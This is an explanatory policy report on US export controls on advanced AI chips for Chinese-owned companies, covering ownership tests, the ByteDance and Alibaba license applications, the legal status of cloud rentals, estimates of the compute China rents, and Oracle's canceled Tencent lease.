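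The assurance is vague about whom it covers. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS didn't define a bona fide operator. It is also unclear whether a company that bought chips without a required license is "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR". The word "otherwise" suggests that BIS meant to overlook the purchase itself, since the assurance would hardly help a Chinese-owned buyer if the purchase disqualified it. BIS can withdraw the assurance at any time.

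BIS left Chinese-owned buyers free to keep using chips sold to them during the year of uncertainty, but the suppliers could still face penalties for those sales. It referred suppliers to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, under which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), reads this referral as a possible sign of closer enforcement and advises companies to review their recent transactions.

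The guidance left other routes open. BIS still did not enforce the worldwide requirement against buyers without a Chinese parent, so a Malaysian-owned data center could import Blackwell servers without a license. The guidance also did not mention renting, although BIS now maintains that the words "for an entity" in the 2023 test covered some rentals all along. McGuire pointed out that it was also unclear whether BIS was enforcing a requirement for foundries such as TSMC to check that they were not making advanced AI chips for Chinese front companies. A Chinese company blocked from buying Nvidia's chips through a subsidiary might instead have used the subsidiary to order chips of its own design. BIS tightened the rules for foundries in November 2026.

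### The ByteDance and Alibaba applications

ByteDance and Alibaba tried to get 1.12 million H200s through the licensing system for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk's account of records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on November 19, 2026. BIS returned all of the applications without action. The committee's announcement gives only overall totals, and the 1.12 million figure comes from ChinaTalk alone.

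That figure is about seven and a half times the 150,000 H200s BIS approved for the two companies inside China. ChinaTalk calculates that the chips would have roughly doubled the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, whereas Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they had asked for.

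The applications may also make BIS's licensing look stricter than it was for chips used in China itself. BIS approved about 26 percent of the 3.4 million chips requested. If that total includes the 1.12 million for Southeast Asia, suppliers sought about 2.28 million for use in China, and BIS approved about 39 percent of those.

BIS returns an application without action when, for example, it is incomplete, the applicant withdraws it or the transaction doesn't need a license. The supplier can apply again, but it has no formal refusal to appeal. ChinaTalk does not report why BIS returned these applications. It is unlikely that BIS thought the sales needed no license, given the presumption of denial it had kept in January and the White House's public statement about Malaysia. For the two companies, the practical effect was the same as a refusal, since the suppliers still had no license to ship.

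The records end in May 2026, so they cover only applications that BIS had received by the time it issued the guidance. A supplier that believed it could sell to Chinese subsidiaries in Malaysia without a license would have had no reason to apply for one. The applications are consistent with Nvidia's account of a letter that required it to seek licenses for these sales. They are weaker evidence about Blackwell chips, and provide little evidence about server makers that had no such letter and might have shipped without applying.

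BIS was more willing to let ByteDance and Alibaba have H200s in China than in Malaysia. This is strange if the purpose is to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, because US officials would probably find it easier to inspect a data center in Johor, Malaysia, than one in Beijing. The White House's explanation was partly commercial. According to The Star, the director of the White House science office said Chinese companies would not be able to use H200s to build overseas data centers that compete with American cloud providers such as Amazon. Another argument, which he is not reported to have made, is that sales for Malaysia would be a greater security risk because Beijing's limits on imports to the mainland would not have restrained them.

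The same policy prevents Chinese companies from redirecting chips they have already received. If Alibaba wanted to move H200s from a warehouse in Hong Kong to its own data center in Malaysia, the shipment would be a reexport to a company with a Chinese parent. It would need a new license, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial.

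## How the rules decide who counts as Chinese-owned

Alibaba and ByteDance were easy to classify when suppliers applied to equip their data centers in Southeast Asia, because both companies have their headquarters in China. Many other buyers are harder to classify, such as a company with Chinese shareholders but a head office in Singapore, or one with a Japanese owner but a Chinese lender. BIS has no single definition of Chinese ownership. It wrote the headquarters test and the Affiliates Rule for different purposes, and either can require a supplier to get a license. The remote access rule of November 2026 also requires suppliers to ask a wider question about their customers' ownership and control, although the answer may not settle whether they need a license.

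### What "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" mean

The headquarters test applies to the company itself as well as its ultimate parent, so it also covers a company headquartered in Shanghai that has a Californian parent and takes delivery in Tokyo.

BIS does not define either term in its published answers about the test. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) uses both terms to explain when suppliers must notify BIS before relying on a License Exception. The answer BIS added in June 2026 concerns only which products the test covers. Suppliers have had to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

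"Headquartered" could refer to where a company is incorporated or to where its senior managers work. The first reading is implausible. The top holding companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so a test based on incorporation would miss the buyers BIS had in mind. US courts face a similar problem when they decide which state a company belongs to. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the Supreme Court chose the company's "nerve center", the place from which its officers direct the business, and told lower courts to disregard a nominal office such as a mail drop. That decision does not bind BIS on export controls, but BIS would probably make a similar argument about a company with a nominal office in Singapore and its managers in Beijing.

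"Ultimate parent" normally means the company at the top of a chain of majority ownership. The parent is easy to identify when each company in the chain owns all of the next, but less clear when two companies own half each, or when the largest of several minority shareholders appoints the managers.

Shareholders' nationality does not matter under the headquarters test. ByteDance counts as Chinese because its headquarters are in Beijing, even though it has said that international investors hold about 60 percent of its shares. The test would not cover a company headquartered in Tokyo even if thousands of private investors in China held most of its shares, because it would still have no Chinese parent.

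The same undefined words can also help a buyer, because they determine who qualifies for the US exemption from the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. A Chinese-founded company with no Chinese parent that moved its head office to California could fall outside the headquarters test and also qualify for this exemption.

### The 50 percent test for listed companies

The Affiliates Rule concerns companies that BIS has restricted by name, mainly on the Entity List. Before BIS issued it, the restrictions generally did not extend to a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* explains that the restrictions applied to the named parties and to some of their branches in the same country. A listed company in Shenzhen could therefore set up a subsidiary under another name, and suppliers could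 sell to it unless it was acting as an agent, front or shell for its parent.

On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. According to Federal Register (2025), the ownership can be direct or indirect, and held by one listed party or by several combined. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) identifies three groups of listed parties: those on the Entity List, those on BIS's Military End-User List, and certain people and companies under US financial sanctions.

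Stakes held by unrelated owners count together. Mondaq's *BIS Rule Significantly Expands Reach Of Entity List Export Controls* (2025) gives the example of a company owned 25 percent by a party on the Entity List and 25 percent by one on the Military End-User List. The rule covers that company and applies the stricter of the two owners' restrictions to it.

Indirect ownership works differently from ordinary financial arithmetic. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) notes that BIS adopted the method the Treasury Department already uses for financial sanctions. Suppose a listed company owns half of company A, A owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C. The listed company's economic share of C is

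0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent.

The rule still covers C. Lowenstein Sandler's *BIS 50 Percent Rule* (2025) explains that a company covered by the rule passes the restrictions down to its 50-percent-owned subsidiaries, so they pass from A to B and from B to C. If the listed company instead owned 49 percent of A, and A owned all of B and B all of C, the listed company's economic share of C would be 49 percent, almost four times as large, but the rule would cover none of the three.

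The Affiliates Rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to the companies it owns, but not to its parent or sister companies. For example, if an unlisted Beijing group owns a listed chip designer and an unlisted cloud company in Malaysia, the rule covers the designer's subsidiaries but not the group or the cloud company. According to Mondaq, BIS advises suppliers only to "act with caution" when a transaction involves a listed company's parent.

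The Affiliates Rule doesn't cover the subsidiaries of Chinese companies that are not on the lists it uses, however large those companies are. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list, but the rule doesn't use that list, and they are evidently not on the Entity List, since BIS approved H200 licenses for them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out that even an owner that meets BIS's definition of a military end user does not count unless BIS has named it on the Military End-User List.

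BIS (2025) says in its answers about the Entity List that other end-use and end-user rules apply whether or not a company is listed. For controlled chips, the headquarters test covers most cases that the Affiliates Rule does not, and it would cover the Beijing group's Malaysian cloud company.

The Affiliates Rule is broader in other ways. It usually covers chips too weak for the headquarters test, and the owner does not have to be Chinese. According to Mondaq, hundreds of listed parties are outside China and Russia, in places including Japan, Switzerland and the European Union.

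The two tests also differ in what the supplier has to know. BIS enforces the Affiliates Rule under strict liability, so a supplier can violate it without knowing about the listed owner, although BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty. The original headquarters test required knowledge. According to The National Law Review, the test is back in section 744.23(a)(3), where that condition applied, now that the AI Diffusion Rule has been rescinded. A supplier misled about a customer's Chinese parent would therefore have a defense, which it would lack if the parent were on the Entity List and the Affiliates Rule were in force.

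### The suspension under the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025. The suspension notice also provided for the rule's automatic return a year later. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) places the suspension in the context of a trade truce between the US and China. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had held trade talks in South Korea that autumn, after which China suspended new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets.

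Days before the rule was due to return, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it until January 10, 2027. The notice gives no reason, but Kharon, which sells data for screening customers, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. Whether the rule returns in January probably depends more on those talks than on how well it works as an export control.

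Until then, the older rule applies again, and a listed company's separate subsidiaries are not automatically restricted. This matters less for controlled chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test still covers a listed Chinese company's subsidiaries. It matters more for weaker chips, and for subsidiaries of listed companies whose ultimate parents are outside the D:5 countries.

### The question about ownership or control

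In the remote access rule, BIS instead wants suppliers and data centers to check whether their customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. That phrase sets no minimum percentage, and the owner does not have to be on a list. The owner can also be an individual, because "persons" in the EAR include people as well as companies. The National Law Review quotes BIS's explanation that the check will stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs."

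For individual owners, location appears to matter most, since The National Law Review describes the check as covering persons "located or headquartered" in the restricted places. Under that wording, the check would cover an American investor living in Shanghai but not a Chinese citizen living in Tokyo.

Law firms describe the legal effect of the check differently. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) separates it from the license requirement, which applies when a data center supplies enough computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a restricted country. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (Jones Day, 2026) says the license requirement extends to customers "owned or controlled by" individuals or entities in those countries.

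The narrower reading is probably right, because in its own summary BIS describes the license requirement in terms of headquarters and mentions ownership and control only when it discusses the checks. On that reading, if a data center reveals that a customer headquartered in Singapore belongs to a person in Shenzhen, that fact alone may not create a license requirement, even though refusing to provide enough information about its customers would give the supplier presumed knowledge of a restricted use. BIS presumably expects the supplier to find out where the customer's managers really work. The headquarters test would cover the customer if they run the company from Shenzhen.

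### Five ownership structures

The table applies the tests to five companies that each want to install H100 servers in Japan. Shipping the servers to Japan does not by itself require a license, so the result depends on the company. The Affiliates Rule column shows the result if that rule were in force.

| Company | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule (suspended until January 10, 2027) | Ownership or control check |
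|---|---|---|---|
| A wholly owned subsidiary of a Beijing company | Covers it, because the ultimate parent is in China | Covers it only if listed parties own at least half of the Beijing company, or if that company is itself listed | Yes: the owner is in China |
| A joint venture owned 49 percent by a Beijing company and 51 percent by a Japanese one | Probably does not cover it, because the majority owner is Japanese | Does not cover it, even if the Beijing company is listed, unless other listed owners hold at least 1 percent | Probably yes: the phrase has no minimum stake |
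| A company with no parent that moves its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore | Does not cover it if the move is genuine | Does not cover it unless listed parties own at least half | Yes, if people or companies in China still own or control it |
| A Chinese group's former Singapore subsidiary, sold to an individual in Shenzhen | Probably does not cover it, because the owner is not a company | Does not cover it unless the individual is listed | Yes: the owner is in China |
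| A Japanese-owned cloud company financed by its Chinese customer | Does not treat the cloud company as Chinese, but may apply if the chips are "for" the customer | Does not cover it, because a loan is not ownership | Depends on whether the loan gives the customer control |

The joint venture's shareholders' agreement may matter more than the ownership percentages. The Beijing company might have the right to appoint the chief executive and approve the budget despite owning only 49 percent. A supplier that defined a parent by control would then treat the venture as Chinese, while one that counted shares would treat it as Japanese. The headquarters test does not specify which definition to use. Control does not affect coverage under the Affiliates Rule, but BIS advises extra checks when a listed company has a minority stake in the customer, shares board members with it or shows other signs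 of control.

If the Beijing company bought another 1 percent of the venture from its Japanese partner, each would own half. The Affiliates Rule would then cover the venture if the Beijing company were listed, because exactly 50 percent ownership is enough. It would be unclear how the headquarters test applies, since the venture would have two equal parents in different countries.

If the rules look to where a company is managed, a Chinese company could probably stop counting as Chinese by moving its board and senior executives to Singapore, even if most of its engineers stayed in Beijing. Changing only its registered address would not be enough. The move would also achieve nothing if a Chinese holding company still owned the Singapore office, because the ultimate parent would still be in China. A company on the BIS Entity List would remain listed after moving, because the restrictions apply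 to the company regardless of its address.

A delivery to Singapore now usually needs a license wherever the company is headquartered, but the location of its headquarters can still affect whether BIS grants one. A company that had genuinely left China could argue that BIS's presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad no longer applied to it.

The sale to an individual exposes a gap in the headquarters test, because the license requirements refer to an "ultimate parent company", and a person is not a company and has no headquarters. If the buyer in Shenzhen holds the shares directly, the former subsidiary may be its own ultimate parent, but the test covers the business if the buyer holds them through a company run from Shenzhen. Coverage therefore depends on how the buyer holds the shares, which has little to do with who can use the chips. Such cases do arise, as in the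 dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that separated from a Chinese gaming group.

An ordinary loan leaves the cloud company's shares with its Japanese owners, however much of the business the loan pays for. The result could change if the customer could convert the debt into shares or take over the shares after a default. If the cloud company gained a Chinese parent this way, the headquarters test would cover later deliveries. The change of ownership probably would not also count as a transfer (in-country) of servers already installed, because the cloud company could keep using them in the same way for the same customer.

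In this case, BIS can also argue from who uses the chips instead of who owns the cloud company. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) reports that BIS regards chips as supplied "for" a Chinese company when that company is, for example, their exclusive or primary user. A customer that finances a data center often reserves most of its capacity, so the arrangement could need a license even though the cloud company has no Chinese owners.

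### How broad a test suppliers can apply

A test of control would cover more of these arrangements than either license test now does. Its main advantage is that companies could not escape it by adjusting a percentage. Under a 50 percent rule, owners can hold a 49 percent stake with strong contractual rights, which can give them nearly everything a majority stake would. BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, but those companies can work out from the rule how much of a subsidiary they would have to sell to avoid it.

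Control is much harder to check than a listing or majority ownership. A supplier can look up a name on a list in seconds, and can often find a majority shareholder in a company register. It usually cannot see the shareholders' agreements, loan terms or informal arrangements between relatives that can give someone control. Two careful suppliers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same customer, which would then buy from the one that approved it.

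Even the simpler 50 percent test proved hard to apply. The Entity List and Military End-User List name more than 3,000 parties, and Mondaq estimates that the Affiliates Rule increased the number of restricted companies to tens of thousands. The US government does not publish a full list of them, and Lowenstein Sandler warn that the Consolidated Screening List, which exporters use to check names, does not include every company the rule covers. ArentFox Schiff note that BIS has suggested private screening services may help.

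A supplier that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how large the stake is or apply for a license. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save only 245 license applications, which is few compared with the number of companies affected. This suggests that most of the burden comes from investigating customers and turning some away.

Screening for control would also produce many false alarms, because few customers are likely to be under hidden Chinese control. As an invented example, suppose 20 of a supplier's 1,000 customers are under such control. If the supplier's checks identify 90 percent of those 20 but also wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 980, it will flag 67 customers, only 18 of them correctly, and miss two. Any screening system has this problem when its target is rare. If the supplier refused every flagged customer, it would lose 49 legitimate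 ones.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centers' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information about their customers' owners that suppliers now need. For example, a Japanese data center might have to renegotiate its contract with a Singapore tenant before it could ask who owns the tenant, and the tenant might refuse.

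The case for a broad test is strongest where there are few transactions and each is large. BIS already applies one to the American laboratories that test H200s bound for China. Companies from D:5 countries may not control these laboratories, and BIS has only a handful to assess. The same reasoning applies to large data centers. The remote access rule's threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, according to The National Law Review, and a supplier selling tens of millions of dollars of servers can afford to investigate the buyer and its main tenants. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centers to make reviewing customers' ownership and control one of their first priorities. A distributor that sells a few servers at a time has much less reason to pay for such an investigation, although the headquarters test applies even to a single chip.

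BIS combines a fairly narrow license test with a broader question for large customers, which is a reasonable compromise. Suppliers can treat signs of Chinese control as a reason to investigate without having to refuse every company with a Chinese investor. But the compromise depends on suppliers being able to apply the license test consistently, and the headquarters test is not yet clear enough for that. BIS could make it much clearer by defining a headquarters as the place from which senior managers run a company, and by explaining how to identify the ultimate parent when the owner is an individual or when two companies own half each.

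## Why renting computing power was long treated as outside the rules

The ownership tests start with the company that receives the chips, and a company that rents computing power doesn't receive any. It sends data and instructions over the internet to computers in someone else's data center and gets results back. In January 2009, BIS concluded that this service was not subject to the EAR, and the cloud industry relied on that conclusion for almost 18 years.

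### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008, an unnamed company asked BIS about "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a provider's computers. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, which is a written answer about how the regulations apply to particular facts. It said the service falls outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

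The EAR control items, meaning physical goods, software and technology (roughly, the technical information needed to develop, make or use a product). An export, reexport or transfer has to involve an item. When a customer in Shanghai runs a calculation on a server in Virginia, the server stays in Virginia and the customer gets back its own processed data. The provider has sold computing power but has not sent the customer anything that could need a license.

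BIS also concluded that when a foreign customer produces data on a provider's machines and sends it abroad, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. By the same reasoning, a cloud company would not be exporting a model's weights if a Chinese customer trained the model on the company's servers and downloaded the weights. Providers also did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

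BIS already regulated remote use in one respect. A License Exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, whether in person or remotely. BIS said this condition still applied to machines supplied to cloud companies, unless the cloud spread its work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. It waived the condition for those clouds because it was impractical, but the condition would be practical for an operator that reserves a particular group of servers for one tenant. BIS therefore believed it could attach conditions on remote use to hardware, as it did for H200s in January 2026.

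BIS extended the reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which covered online stores whose customers run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS said that these stores do not export software, because the customer's data travels to the server and back but the program does not, though they may export technology. Some foreign governments could therefore use encryption software on a US server that they would have needed a license to download. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist view, since someone who runs Photoshop on a remote server uses it as if it were installed at home, apart from a slight lag.

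BIS still lists the 2009 opinion on its website. But an advisory opinion applies only to the facts BIS was given, and BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. In 2008, those facts included a provider that could not see what its customers were running, a very different situation from that of a data center that buys thousands of chips for one known AI developer.

According to WilmerHale, BIS nevertheless appeared to believe that it needed a new law to regulate remote access, because it supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed two versions of the bill, but neither became law. So BIS's later claim that the 2023 headquarters test had covered some rentals surprised many of the companies involved.

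### Limits that already applied

A rental could still break the rules under the 2009 opinion. A provider that gave a customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and technical help, was exporting those items. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the customer also could not receive source code or a software license key. These conditions were fairly easy to meet because cloud customers generally connected with open-source software, and the EAR do not cover published software.

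Section 744.6 of the EAR also restricts what "US persons", including American citizens and companies, may do for others, even when no controlled item is involved. BIS confirmed that renting out computing power counts as a service under this section. A US provider therefore needed a license if it knew the service would directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.

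Whether customers on government lists could rent computing power depended on the list. The Treasury Department's financial sanctions can cover services, and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) advised that Treasury would probably object if a US cloud company served anyone Treasury had blocked. Under the 2009 reasoning, the Entity List did not cover rentals, so a listed Chinese company could rent servers that it could not buy. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have tried to get restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

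BIS added a further limit on May 13, 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In a policy statement that it described as an update to its earlier opinions, BIS (2025) warned that three activities might need a license:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
- switching chips already in a data center to such training
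- supporting such training as a US person.

A license was necessary only if the party involved knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, meaning the intelligence and reconnaissance arms of the armed forces, not the military as a whole. A Malaysian data center could therefore train a shopping assistant for Alibaba without a license. The statement also did not mention inference, so it was unclear whether a provider could run a finished model for the same customers.

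Although the statement was not a regulation, it made it harder for exporters to claim ignorance. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that such guidance can give exporters the "knowledge" that triggers a license requirement. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies had broken no rules.

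The knowledge condition was still a serious weakness. Cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan notes that they could technically do so. There may also be few warning signs, because a general-purpose language model looks much the same in training whether a bank or an intelligence service will use it later.

The 2025 statement also moved away from BIS's reasoning in 2009, when the agency considered only what passed between provider and customer. BIS now treated the purpose of the customer's work as part of the chips' end use, so an operator could make a regulated transfer by taking on a new job. BIS applied this only to weapons and military intelligence, but the same argument could cover ordinary commercial work if a rule restricted that work.

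### Three arrangements that people call rental

The word "rental" covers arrangements that give the customer very different degrees of control.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who controls the machines | What passes to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly cloud use | The cloud company | The cloud company, which can move the customer's work to other machines | Computing time, but no item |
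| Long lease of a whole cluster | The operator or its financiers | The operator maintains them, but the customer decides what they run | Exclusive use for years, but no item on the 2009 reasoning |
| Housing a customer's own servers (co-location) | The customer | The customer; the data center supplies space, power and cooling | The servers, which someone has to export or transfer to the customer |

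Hourly rental is closest to what BIS considered in 2009. Customers pay for the time they use, and prices move with demand. An hour on one Nvidia B300, a newer chip in the same family as the B200, cost $7.72 at the end of October 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

Chinese AI developers have relied more on long leases, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that the two companies leased capacity from non-Chinese operators that owned and ran the machines. Tan reports that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years at a time, which may be most of a chip's useful life.

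The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* traced one such lease. The Indonesian telecom company Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 server racks containing 2,304 Blackwell chips. The seller was Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker whose parent is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had helped it line up a customer, the Shanghai startup INF Tech.

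The newspaper found no evidence that the deals broke US law. The chips went to an Indonesian company in Indonesia, and INF Tech received only computing power. Neither step needed a license under the usual understanding of the rules, although together they gave a Shanghai company the use of a Blackwell cluster. However, one of Indosat's two parents is the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, and the headquarters test would have been an obstacle if CK Hutchison had been the ultimate parent.

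Several companies can stand between the chips and the people who use them. Verdict's *Oracle to establish cloud services centre in Indonesia* (2025) reports that Oracle planned to lease entire data centers on the Indonesian island of Batam from DayOne, a Singapore company, for its cloud business. In an arrangement like this, DayOne owns the building, Oracle runs the cloud, and Oracle's customer may be a third company. Asking who owns the data center can therefore mislead, because the owner of the building may own none of the servers.

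In co-location, the customer rents only the building's services. If ByteDance put its own H100s in a Malaysian-owned building, the headquarters test would apply to the delivery. The 2009 opinion would not help, because it concerns computing capacity, not the delivery of a computer. The same would be true if an operator handed servers over to the customer to keep elsewhere but called the contract a lease.

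### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the industry knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent in total. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer. Researchers have had to estimate the total from press reports, tender documents, company accounts and satellite images.

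They usually express the result in H100 equivalents, which they get by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. Like TPP, this measure ignores memory speed. It also ignores software.

| Estimate | Rented capacity, in H100 equivalents | Share of China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | About 1.03 million (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) | More than a third |
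| King, May 2026 | Between 670,000 and 9 million, probably near the low end | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | About 1 million in 2026 | About 24 percent by the end of the year |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About a fifth |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* set a range for each known or suspected cluster, added a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and ran a simulation that repeatedly drew values from those ranges. The cluster with the largest uncertainty was one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The article calls the rental estimate "the mother of all uncertainties".

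A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI services would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. This supports the April estimate for China as a whole but provides little evidence about rentals, because demand would be the same if the chips were smuggled.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets upper and lower limits on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The upper limit is 9 million H100 equivalents, which is all the capacity that anyone could rent, and Chinese companies plainly did not rent it all. King calculates it by taking the 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracting chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't offer cloud services, and capacity set aside for leading US AI developers. The lower limit of 670,000 comes from reported rentals.

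The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It forecast that rentals would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, or 31 percent of the total according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The forecast predates BIS's November rule.

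ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of China's computing power fell from more than a third to about a fifth in seven months, although its estimate of the amount rented rose. The share fell because ChinaTalk's new model puts China's total much higher. If the 1.2 million H100 equivalents rented are a fifth of the total, the total is roughly 6 million. Some of that increase comes from new chips and some from the change of model, so the two shares do not show a trend. The estimates of the amount rented are much closer to each other, at around a million H100 equivalents, but they probably draw on many of the same news reports.

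Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they tend to be in large clusters. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for training the most advanced models, and estimates that rentals make up a third of that capacity, though it calls its numbers "illustrative, not gospel". In April, it had doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. That doubt seems misplaced, because the heavy communication in training is between chips in the same cluster, and developers can send their data in advance. The Wall Street Journal has reported that some developers carried data abroad on hard drives in suitcases.

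Epoch AI, a research group, monitors large data centers around the world. ChinaTalk calculates that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Johor's true share is probably lower, since small clusters and capacity spread across ordinary clouds are harder to spot. The Institute for Progress estimates that about three-quarters of China's rented capacity is in Southeast Asia as a whole.

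The largest Johor site shows how indirect the evidence is. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the site holds 584,000 H100 equivalents, up from 282,000 in January 2026. Epoch AI infers this from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company statements, and lists the owner of the chips as unknown. The increase since January comes from four buildings that looked mostly complete in April. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to reach full capacity, so it counted them as operational in October. More than half of the estimate therefore depends on construction and installation having gone as expected.

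### Oracle's lease to Tencent

In the fall of 2026, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had agreed to rent Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in several Southeast Asian data centers for five years, for an estimated $7 billion. This was Tencent's largest reported foreign lease. On November 4, the newspaper reported that Oracle had canceled the contract after US officials raised concerns. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions (*Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026).

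Tencent was to pay about 30 percent, or $2.1 billion, in advance, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). The price per chip works out as

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) = about $1.60 an hour.

That is far below the $7.72 hourly price of a B300. A large customer that commits for five years can expect a big discount, but the gap may also mean that many of the chips were older models. The lease would have equaled about 8 percent of ChinaTalk's November estimate of rented capacity if the chips were all H100s, or about 19 percent if they were all B200s.

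US officials apparently stopped the lease when no rule clearly prohibited it, and BIS published one 12 days later. Oracle is an American company and had good reason to listen to them. Informal pressure would probably work less well on a Japanese or Malaysian operator. It also did not end every American lease, since Infobae reports that ByteDance and Alibaba kept large contracts with US providers. Tencent was under pressure in China too, where officials from its home province of Guangdong visited to ask it to support Chinese chips.

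### The case for leaving rental open, and the reply

Supporters of rental argue, much as Huang does for chip sales, that it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and brings in money for American companies. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips still writes software for them, while Nvidia earns money from the hardware and a US cloud company may earn the rent. Even so, Nvidia has told cloud companies that they must get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese customers, according to Financial Times reporting cited in TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*.

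Rental also leaves the United States with more control than a sale, because the operator of a data center abroad can cut off a Chinese tenant, while a chip in Beijing is beyond US reach. Tan says Washington could cut off access if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once, since China would then have a strong reason to replace American chips. Chinese use of American clouds might also help US intelligence agencies, which have legal powers to collect information on foreigners from US providers. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer third countries for this reason, which reduces the benefit.

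Critics reply that it makes little sense to forbid selling a chip to a Chinese company while letting that company use all of the chip's computing power. They say this access gives Chinese developers time to catch up with American ones without making them loyal customers. They also say it weakens Washington's bargaining position over chip sales, because Beijing can refuse H200s while its companies use better chips abroad.

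China's top developers did depend on Nvidia hardware, at least for a time. They kept using it for their flagship models despite official pressure to use Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. But rentals probably took little business from Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports a supply of up to 3.5 million chips for China in 2026, including about 1 million made overseas, against demand of well over 5 million. With a shortage that large, Huawei could sell nearly everything it made whether or not ByteDance rented in Johor. The rented chips mostly added to China's computing power, which is the critics' main objection.

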